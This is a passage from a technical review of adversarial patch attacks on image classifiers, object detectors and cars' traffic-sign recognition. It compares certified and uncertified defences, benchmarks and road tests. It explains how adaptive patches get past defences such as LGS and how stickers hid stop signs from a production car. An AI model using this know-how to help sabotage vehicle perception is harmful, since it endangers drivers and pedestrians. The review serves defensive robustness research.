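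In return, *MRCert* offers a certificate for images that may already contain a patch. The correct label isn't available in use, and checking that every pair of masks leaves the classifier's own label unchanged can't certify an image on which a patch has fooled the classifier. If the image would otherwise be certified, one mask hides the patch and brings back the correct label, so the check always fails. PatchCleanser can still return the correct label in these cases, but without a guarantee the user can rely on. Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at once to provide that guarantee. Among images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended model, their method returned a correct, certified label for 35.1%, compared with none for PatchCURE. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

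All these certificates depend on the threat model. The standard one allows a single square patch with any content, anywhere in the image, up to a size the defender chooses in advance. If the real patch is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. Defenders can allow for more kinds of patch, but certified accuracy falls. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area, and 45.8% against two such squares. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

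The certificate also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged, so it doesn't cover fog, a new camera or a projector that lights up the whole sign. It applies only to the classifier with the defence installed. Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set and estimates how the defended model will do on similar images. Xiang and colleagues say they don't guarantee the label of any individual image outside the test set.

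Results on one kind of image may not carry over to another. When Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to normally trained road-sign classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. A single mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. They raised the certified share to 60.0% by training the classifier on signs with pairs of masks applied. They trained each model once and tested on 2,000 images, but a 55-point improvement is too large to be due to chance.

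### Certificates for object detectors

Certification has made less progress for detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against patches that hide objects, could certify about 30% of the objects in VOC and 10% in COCO, two standard photo collections. These figures held only for a 1% patch placed far from the object.

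ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out one side of the image and then the other. Wherever the patch is, at least one line misses it, so one of the masked images contains no patch. If enough of the object is visible in that image, the detector can still find it. ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates. Xiang and colleagues report two to six times as many certified objects as DetectorGuard, with a loss of about one percentage point on clean images.

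They measure certified recall, the share of labelled objects that the defence provably detects. It sets a lower standard than ordinary detection scores. A box b′ counts if it has the right class and covers more than a fraction T of the true box b:

|b ∩ b′| / |b| > T

The box may be much too large or cover only part of a pedestrian. The certificate covers only attacks that use a single patch to hide objects. It doesn't cover a patch that makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

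### Eleven defences on the same patches

Most defences for object detectors have no proof of robustness. They try to find and remove the patch or weaken its effect, and their developers usually choose their own attacks and settings for testing. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore tested eleven defences under the same conditions. Nine had no proof, and the other two were DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. The attacks either hid people or made the detector report people who weren't there.

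The table shows average precision in detecting people under hiding attacks, for six of the nine defences without proofs. The mean covers all eleven detectors, and the last column gives the worst result for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | What it does | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | uses a generative model to find areas unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
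| PAD | segments the image and removes suspected patches | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | smooths areas where pixel values change abruptly | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | segments the image and removes suspected patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| DIFFender | uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three defences perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet does much better in the worst case, which matters more because attackers can choose their method. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

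NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was average at this, left attackers with the lowest success rate. A developer who chose a defence by how accurately it located patches would therefore have missed the most effective one. Most of the defences did little against patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog. Under one such attack, average precision was 73.5% with or without SAC. These patches also did less damage to undefended systems, so there was less for a defence to recover.

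Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames of them with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. The attacks weakened in brighter light and at greater distances, and average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on. Each type of patch had only 18 frames across all these conditions, so the experiment can show broad trends but not how well a defence works against a particular patch at a particular distance.

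Defences that did well on image files generally did well on the photographs too, except for PAD. PAD found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them as well, so the detector missed them just as it would have in a successful attack. As a result, several defences that had ranked below PAD did better on the photographs.

### Attackers who know the defence

The ranking in the table applies to attackers who optimised their patches against the detector and ignored the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the patch to defeat both. For example, LGS detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so the attacker can give more weight to smoothness when optimising the patch. The patch then still fools the detector but no longer has the abrupt changes that LGS removes.

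Adaptive attacks by Zheng and colleagues got past many of the defences. SAC, which had doubled average precision against ordinary patches, was easy to bypass. NutNet, which ranked first against ordinary patches, was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender, which had the lowest mean of all nine. Zmask and Jedi, which are not in the table, held up relatively well because they respond to properties that patches seem to need, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

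PAD was largely unaffected, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its large segmentation model, because this makes it hard for the attacker to calculate how to change the patch. They similarly attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations are reasons to doubt how robust the defences are. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences which deprive the attacker of useful gradients give a false sense of security. An attacker who can't calculate the best change to each pixel can still try patches made on other models, or improve a patch by trial and error.

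The road-sign experiment may have greatly overestimated PatchCleanser's robustness, because Saxena and colleagues aimed their attack at the undefended classifier. With PatchCleanser around a normally trained ResNet-50, accuracy under this attack was 74.6%, but the proof covered only 4.8% of images. An adaptive attack might have lowered the accuracy considerably, but without one the size of the drop is unknown. Developers of newer defences sometimes run adaptive attacks. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to replace patches with harmless content, includes them in its evaluation.

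The same problem affects comparisons between defences with and without proofs. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the detector YOLOv3 with one patch per scene, average precision was 87.4% with NutNet, which has no proof, and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which has one. They conclude that defences without proofs perform better, but this comparison covers only the attack they used. A patch designed to defeat NutNet could lower its figure, whereas no patch within the threat model can hide the objects that ObjectSeeker has certified.

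## Photographs, composites and reconstructed scenes

To work in the physical world, a patch must remain effective after printing and under changes in lighting, distance and camera angle. Testers can measure this by printing and photographing the patch, pasting it into real photographs with matching perspective and lighting, placing it in a driving simulator, or embedding it in a 3D reconstruction of a real place.

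| Method | What is real | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|
| Printing and photographing | patch, object, light and camera | the patch; in a laboratory also distance, angle and lighting |
| Pasting into photographs | object, background and camera | the patch; viewpoint and light come with the photograph |
| Simulator | only the model under test | everything in the scene, including weather |
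| 3D reconstruction | the place and the object, as recorded | the patch and the camera's position, direction and zoom |

Photographs give the most direct evidence, but each one records a single distance, angle and lighting condition. With a virtual camera, the tester can try thousands of views, but then has to show that the model fails on rendered images in the same cases as it would on real ones.

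### Printed patches in public places

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published what they believe was the first public collection of photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. They optimised 60 patches to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple or a person. Each of 20 volunteers used a phone to photograph three of the patches, printed ten inches wide on matte card, in public places. The collection contains 1,011 photographs, and the patch generally fills about 2% of the image.

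An attack counted as successful if the detector reported any object with confidence above 0.3 in a box that overlapped the patch and was at most twice the patch's size. In a targeted attack, the reported object also had to be the intended one. For comparison, the team pasted the same patches into ordinary photographs. The table gives the share of images in which each detector was fooled by patches made for it.

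| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and photography don't explain all of this drop, because the pasted patches were also larger, covering 5% to 25% of the image. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10%, targeted attacks succeeded more often in photographs (15%) than in pasted images (7%). The rate for any object still fell, from 80% in pasted images to 41% in photographs.

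The "any object" figures probably overstate what the optimised patterns achieved. In the pasted images, detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that shape and bright colours caused some of the errors. The volunteers photographed no plain or random patches, so nobody can subtract that effect from the figures.

*APRICOT* remains useful for testing defences, and *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches for that purpose. But the patches are fixed and target three detectors from before 2020. Running a new detector on the photographs shows how well old patches transfer to it, but not its worst-case performance.

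### Screens and cardboard cut-outs

*APRICOT*'s volunteers chose their own scenes, so distance, angle and light all varied at once. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a laboratory protocol that controls these conditions. A life-size cardboard cut-out of a celebrity stands in for the person, and a digital screen displays the patch, so the tester can switch patches without moving anything. The team filmed six cut-outs under fixed lighting from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score in each frame.

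They repeated the tests with a black screen and with random noise. These controls matter because the detector's score for a cut-out tended to fall with distance even without a patch. Without them, a tester would blame the patch for some misses at 9 metres that distance alone had caused.

The team's patches are made of small blocks of uniform colour, which should survive blurring better than fine detail. On image files, the best of them cut average precision for people to 16%, compared with 25% for a well-known 2019 design and 92% for random noise. The new patches also did better than the 2019 design at most distances and angles in the laboratory, but the results were erratic. The effect generally shrank with distance, though some cut-outs produced large spikes, and attacks tended to be strongest from head-on.

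Bagley and colleagues also ran physical black-box tests, but write that transfer was too weak to be worth reporting. On image files, one of the same patches had cut the average precision of YOLOv5n, a small unseen detector, to 27%. Transfer was therefore weaker in the physical tests, but without figures nobody can say by how much. The protocol also uses a screen, which gives off its own light, so it does not test the effects of ink, paper or shadow.

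Most physical tests are much smaller, and some use measures that overstate the attack's success. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), undefended models classified a patched speed-limit sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases and defended models in 12. The cases come from photographs of one sign at four distances, each run through four models, so they are not independent. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

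*TPatch* (2024), which tests a patch that works only when the attacker triggers it, reports 88.4% success at hiding objects in image files and 100% in outdoor tests with a vehicle. The outdoor figure comes from the best run of 150 consecutive frames, so it doesn't show that the patch worked better outdoors.

### Patches pasted onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023) is a benchmark designed to make digital patch tests more realistic while keeping their scale. It contains 8,433 street photographs from around the world with 14,651 annotated road signs. The annotations let a program paste any patch onto any of the signs with suitable perspective and brightness.

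For the perspective, software fits a shape to the sign's outline, finds four reference points on it and calculates how a flat patch would look from the camera's position. (Triangular signs yield only three points, so the fit is simpler.) For the light, it changes each pixel value P of the patch to

P′ = αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign in shadow has a 20th percentile of 0.1 and an 80th of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. A black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one becomes 0.4, so the patch has about the same brightness range as the sign around it.

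To check the realism of digitally pasted patches, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They pasted the patch into the photographs without one and compared the results with the photographs of the printed patch. Using full perspective reduced the error in the position of the patch's corners by a third compared with only moving and resizing it. Pixel values were off by about 0.11. The team chose the best settings on these same pairs and didn't compare detector outputs. The check is therefore evidence that pasted patches look realistic, but not that they fool a detector as often as printed ones.

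The attacks were white-box. For each type of sign, the team optimised one patch on a few photographs and tested it on the rest. They also ran a simple synthetic test, common in earlier work. For this test, they optimised and tested patches on a standard drawing of each sign, slightly rotated and placed at random on a background photograph. The table gives results for a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs, defined by shape and size. Attack success is the share of signs that the detector found without the patch but missed or misclassified with it, averaged over the groups. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is two patches, each 10 by 20 inches.

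| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
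| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The drawn signs exaggerated the attack's success in every row. Lighting explains part of the gap. When the team left out the brightness correction, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, because the patches were too vivid for their surroundings. Perspective had a smaller effect.

The synthetic test was also poor at showing which signs were most at risk. Against YOLOF, the small patch succeeded on 100% of the drawn signs in seven of the 11 groups, but its success rate on real signs in those groups ranged from 25% to 89%. Against Faster R-CNN, attacks succeeded more often on large rectangles than on medium ones in the synthetic test (85% and 51%), but less often on real signs (10% and 34%). Upside-down triangles were the hardest target for both detectors, in the synthetic test and on real signs.

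Adversarial training, which means training the detector on correctly labelled patched images, reduced the small patch's success rate to between 0.1% and 12.7%. In a fuller version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches. When they covered whole signs with a patch in the 11-group version, DINO still got about a third of them right, probably from the outline alone, which would do little to help a car tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

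### Patches inside a simulator

In a simulator, the tester can repeat a scene exactly while changing only the camera or the weather. Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used it to generate images from more than 40 angles, 20 distances and 20,000 positions, far more than anyone could photograph. The results were similar in different kinds of weather.

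Even in a simulator test, the patch may be added after the scene is rendered. An evaluation set-up from a US defence research programme pasted patches onto finished CARLA images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) changed this set-up so that CARLA renders the patch as part of the scene, and lighting, materials, weather and nearby objects affect its appearance.

A simulated test may also use a different detector from the one that will be deployed. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers trained two YOLO detectors on CARLA images, then attacked them. Random patches caused some errors and optimised patches caused more. But a manufacturer wouldn't release a detector trained on simulated streets, so these failure rates don't directly measure a product's. *PADetBench* (2024) reviewed the existing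 benchmarks, including several built on CARLA, and concluded that the field still lacked a comprehensive and rigorous benchmark for physical attacks on detectors.

### Patches in a reconstructed place

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs a real place from photographs and moves a virtual camera through it. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the photographs.

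The researchers then choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise a patch for it with an existing attack method. To put the patch into the reconstruction, the software recolours blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones until the anchor view matches the attacked image. Other views have no attacked image to match, so the software penalises changes outside the patch. It also keeps the new blobs on the surface. The patch then stays fixed, and only the camera changes.

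The aim is to map the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

Each θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's position relative to the object, the direction the camera points, and lens settings such as zoom. Θ is the full range of conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, the tester samples conditions and reports success rates for ranges of distance or angle, because an average over all of Θ would depend on how many difficult views the tester included.

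To validate the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera position for each attacked photograph and rendered the reconstruction from there. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean render. The table shows how often a classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

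| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
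| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | all | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The paper's main result is 99.30% agreement with the real photographs, against 93.54% for pasting. Each figure is 100% minus the difference between the overall success rates in the bottom row. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the figures don't show whether the same images succeeded or failed in both versions. A program that ignored the images and randomly marked them as successes 45% of the time would score 99.7%.

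The separate rows are better evidence, and they also favour *AdvScene*. Its average error across the eight rows is 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for pasting. The biggest difference is in close views from the side, where pasting predicted 59.9% success and the real patch almost never worked. According to Yuan and Zhang, pasting can preserve a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at such angles. Beyond 3 metres, however, *AdvScene* greatly overestimated the attack's success, and pasting was more accurate. The pasting baseline had no brightness correction and is not the method used in *REAP*, so its failure doesn't show that *REAP* has the same fault.

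After the validation, Yuan and Zhang applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 road scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They rendered 2,457 views per scene and varied nine camera settings one at a time. In the CO3D scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly as the camera moved away. Rotating the camera about its own line of sight made less difference. For attacks that hide objects, the team subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch. The remaining failures also declined away from the anchor view, in a different pattern for each of the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

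In the Waymo scenes, the hiding attacks faded sooner and their envelopes were more lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side and the anchor view wasn't head-on, so moving the camera one way, but not the other, made the sign more oblique or pushed it towards the edge of the frame. The validation conditions were less similar to these scenes than to the CO3D ones. The validation used a classifier and was most accurate within 3 metres, while a car's camera usually sees road signs from farther away.

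### Distance, angle and light

Distance weakens a patch mainly because fewer pixels capture its pattern. A patch twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, and each pixel blends colours that were separate up close. In *AdvScene*'s real photographs, attacks viewed from nearly head-on succeeded about 61% of the time at 1 to 3 metres and 25% beyond that. Patches worn by people in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and the vehicle tests in *TPatch* had a maximum range of about 6 metres. These ranges depend on the patch size and the camera, so they aren't limits for patches in general.

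Viewing angle has a less regular effect. In close views in *AdvScene*, success fell as the angle widened, as expected, because a flat patch appears half as wide from 60 degrees to the side. At 1 to 3 metres, however, the real patches succeeded more often beyond 45 degrees than from head-on. The paper doesn't explain this. With only seven objects, the result may reflect which ones the team photographed from those positions.

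*AdvScene*'s patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view unless the team had optimised them with expectation over transformation. Geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, accounted for most of the improvement. Patches optimised with only blur and noise, or only reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views.

The effects of light are less well understood. The correction in *REAP* covers brightness and contrast but not glare, coloured light or printing errors, and *AdvScene* doesn't vary the light. The defence benchmark's small set of phone photographs suggested only that brighter light weakens attacks.

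### Are patches a smaller threat than researchers thought?

Hingun and colleagues suggest that adversarial patches may be a smaller threat than previously believed. Across 100 types of sign, a small patch raised the share of signs that undefended detectors missed by only 11 to 18 percentage points, even though the attacker had white-box access. Other measurements support this. *APRICOT*'s patches did much worse in photographs than in image files, the laboratory tests found little physical transfer, and *AdvScene*'s patches were less effective outside the view they were made for. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch to another scene with the same kind of object, the targeted success rate fell almost to the level without a patch.

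However, the evidence from *REAP* is weaker than its summary suggests. Hingun and colleagues write that the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 8 to 12 percentage points in the 11-group version, but their table shows increases of 23 to 32. Large patches succeeded on 82% to 86% of signs in that version. The team argues that people would notice patches this large, but that helps only if someone is looking and recognises the patch as an attack.

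Stronger attacks could also raise the rates. The two methods tested in *REAP* date from 2018, and the main experiments optimised each patch on only 5 photographs, or 50 in the 11-group version. When *REAP* made a separate patch for every sign, success against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. The paper treats this as an upper limit for any attack. That holds only if the optimiser found the best possible patches, and it may not have, because it was run for 100 steps instead of 1,000 to save time.

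A low success rate can also result from poor settings. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) first tested an attack on signs using sticker positions that an earlier team had published for stop signs, and the attack did badly. Combining it with a method that searches for good positions and letting the stickers be any colour made it more effective.

A manufacturer also can't use averages over research models to predict how vulnerable its own detector would be. An attacker needs only one widely used system with a weakness, and can put copies of the same sticker on many signs. The 39% average for Faster R-CNN includes 89% for small diamond-shaped signs and 6% for large ones, on which the same patch covers less of the surface. The success rate on octagonal signs, the shape of a stop sign, was 28% for Faster R-CNN and 2% for DINO. These rates are also based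 on single photographs, so they don't measure how often a car would miss a sign throughout its approach.

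## Tests on cars sold to the public

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that detects road signs through a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the dashboard. Manufacturers don't publish the models it uses, so outside testers have to treat the car as a black box. They make an adversarial sign using their own models, drive the car past it and record what the dashboard shows.

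### Speed-limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign recognition system. The team, from the car-electronics maker Harman, tried to make a car read one speed limit as another. They altered the whole face of each sign, rather than adding a patch, using grey marks that could pass for wear or sun damage. They optimised the marks with expectation over transformation, on classifiers they had trained on German speed-limit signs.

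The team expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on the car and didn't want to print hundreds of full-size signs to find them. So they first showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran a separate classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The team chose from these by hand, considering the scores and how visible the changes were, and printed their final selection.

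They then drove the car around a track in the Negev desert for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, past a mix of altered and clean signs, and read the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

That figure applies only to one unnamed car and to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. An attacker could select signs in the same way, so the threat to that car was real, but nobody knows what share of the 1,500 designs would have worked. The figure also depends on how the team defined success. They counted an attack as successful if the car reported the false speed limit or if the system froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 800 metres. If the system didn't react to the sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because they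 considered ignoring an adversarial sign a valid response. Later studies count the same outcome as a success for the attacker, since the driver never sees the speed limit.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on production cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model year. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't name the cars, but the four are among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

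The team tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign keep the system from reporting it. Appearing attacks do the opposite and make the system report a sign that isn't there. The team chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had transferred between academic models in physical tests. For each attack, they made patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign on each of two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Car 2 recognises both signs, and Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limit signs. Three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign give 30 combinations.

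The researchers drove past each sign three times on the roof of a car park. Hiding a stop sign counted as a success if the car hadn't displayed it by the time it passed the sign. Hiding a speed limit counted if the car didn't display the limit on passing the sign, which is when these systems normally show a new limit. Without stickers, every car reported every sign. The table shows the number of successful drives, with the results for both substitute models combined.

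| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, Car 1 | Stop sign, Car 2 | Speed limit, Cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two, both against Car 2's stop-sign function, worked in all three runs. One used an RP2 patch made on Faster R-CNN, and the other used a SIB patch made on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67% (6 of 90 drives), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

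The attacks' ranking by transfer rate in the original papers didn't hold either. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had the highest reported rate and had fooled an unnamed production car in an earlier test by its creators. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, but its Faster R-CNN patch hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs.

UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced the study under a headline about safety deficiencies in driverless vehicles and stressed in its press release how cheap and easy the attacks were. The cars in the study had human drivers, and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations worked.

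### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the low success rate was related to how cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past where the sign had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every trial, even after 60 seconds, and Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. The three cars evidently stored the sign with its position and cleared it only after passing that position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

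A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, because a single detection stores the sign in memory. An appearing attack needs only one false detection. A defence against hiding therefore has to restore detection of the sign only once, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach.

Memory doesn't fully explain the results. Car 1 resisted every attack without such memory, and both successful patches worked on Car 2, which had it. Perhaps most of the patches failed to transfer to the models in these cars. The team couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they couldn't see the cars' frame-by-frame detections. The successes on Car 2 are striking because the patches had to keep the car from registering the sign throughout a slow approach of about 50 metres.

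### Every moment or any moment

Most earlier studies measured success at the model level, frame by frame. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), researchers filmed altered stop signs from a moving vehicle, took every tenth frame, cropped each one to the sign and ran their own classifier on it. One design succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. System-level success instead depends on what the complete system reports or does over a whole drive-past.

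Suppose a car's approach consists of ten segments, each long enough for the system to memorise a sign. An attack succeeds in each segment with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

- hiding a real sign: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- making a false sign appear: 1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999999999

A tester who averaged over segments would report a 90% success rate for both attacks. If each attack had a 50% chance of success per segment, the hiding attack would succeed in about 0.1% of drives and the appearing attack in about 99.9%.

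Real segments are unlikely to be independent, because the print, the light and the model stay the same throughout the drive. A patch that works at 20 metres will probably work at 18 metres too. If all ten segments succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work in 90% of drives. For most patches, the chance of hiding the sign is probably between 35% and 90%.

### A score for the whole approach

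Few researchers can get hold of several cars, so Wang and colleagues propose two scores that estimate system-level success from frame-by-frame tests on ordinary models. The tester divides the detection distance d into n equal segments and measures fᵢ, the share of frames in segment i in which the attack succeeds. A car travelling at speed v that needs time t to memorise a sign covers a distance of vt in that time. It therefore has d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign over the whole approach, or d/(nvt) in each measured segment. The scores for hiding and appearing attacks are:

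SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

The symbol ∏ᵢ means multiplying the terms for all n segments. If an attack always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other, its average success rate per frame is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

The team printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors over 30 metres and applied the new score. The white-box rows show each patch's results on the model its creators optimised it for, and the transfer rows show averages over six other models.

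| Hiding attack | Access | Average success per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In white-box tests, SIB keeps about half of its success rate because it still works in 56.6% of frames at its worst distance. RP2 and FTE work in 10.0% and 3.1% of frames at their worst distances, and good results at other distances can't make up for this.

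The new scores also reverse the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks. The SIB paper includes one of each, and its hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as its appearing attack in the white-box setting. Under the new scores, the appearing attack leads by 87.6% to 45.1%, and by 64.2% to 12.4% on unseen models. The SIB paper also introduced a design meant to make false signs work over a wider range of distances. When Wang and colleagues added it to RP2's appearing attack, success per frame improved by about 22%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

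These scores are better for ranking attacks than for predicting what a particular car will do, because they depend heavily on t. The memory test showed that a t of one second is enough for three of the cars, but they may need much less. The team therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For the white-box SIB attack at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 70% if the car needs one second and 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The 45.1% in the table is an average over that range.

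### Limits of the rooftop tests

For safety, the team drove at only 5 mph, and by their own formula, slow driving makes it harder to hide a sign. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph, so the system has seven times as many chances to memorise the sign. Some patches that failed on the roof might work at normal speeds. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, and brighter light weakened attacks in the photographs that Zheng and colleagues took for their comparison of defences. The low speed and the bright light probably both made the attacks less likely to succeed.

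None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5% compared with 60.5%). Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

With only three runs per combination, an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, since no combination produced a mixture of successes and failures. That is plausible for the same car on the same afternoon, but the results are weak evidence for other weather or roads. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

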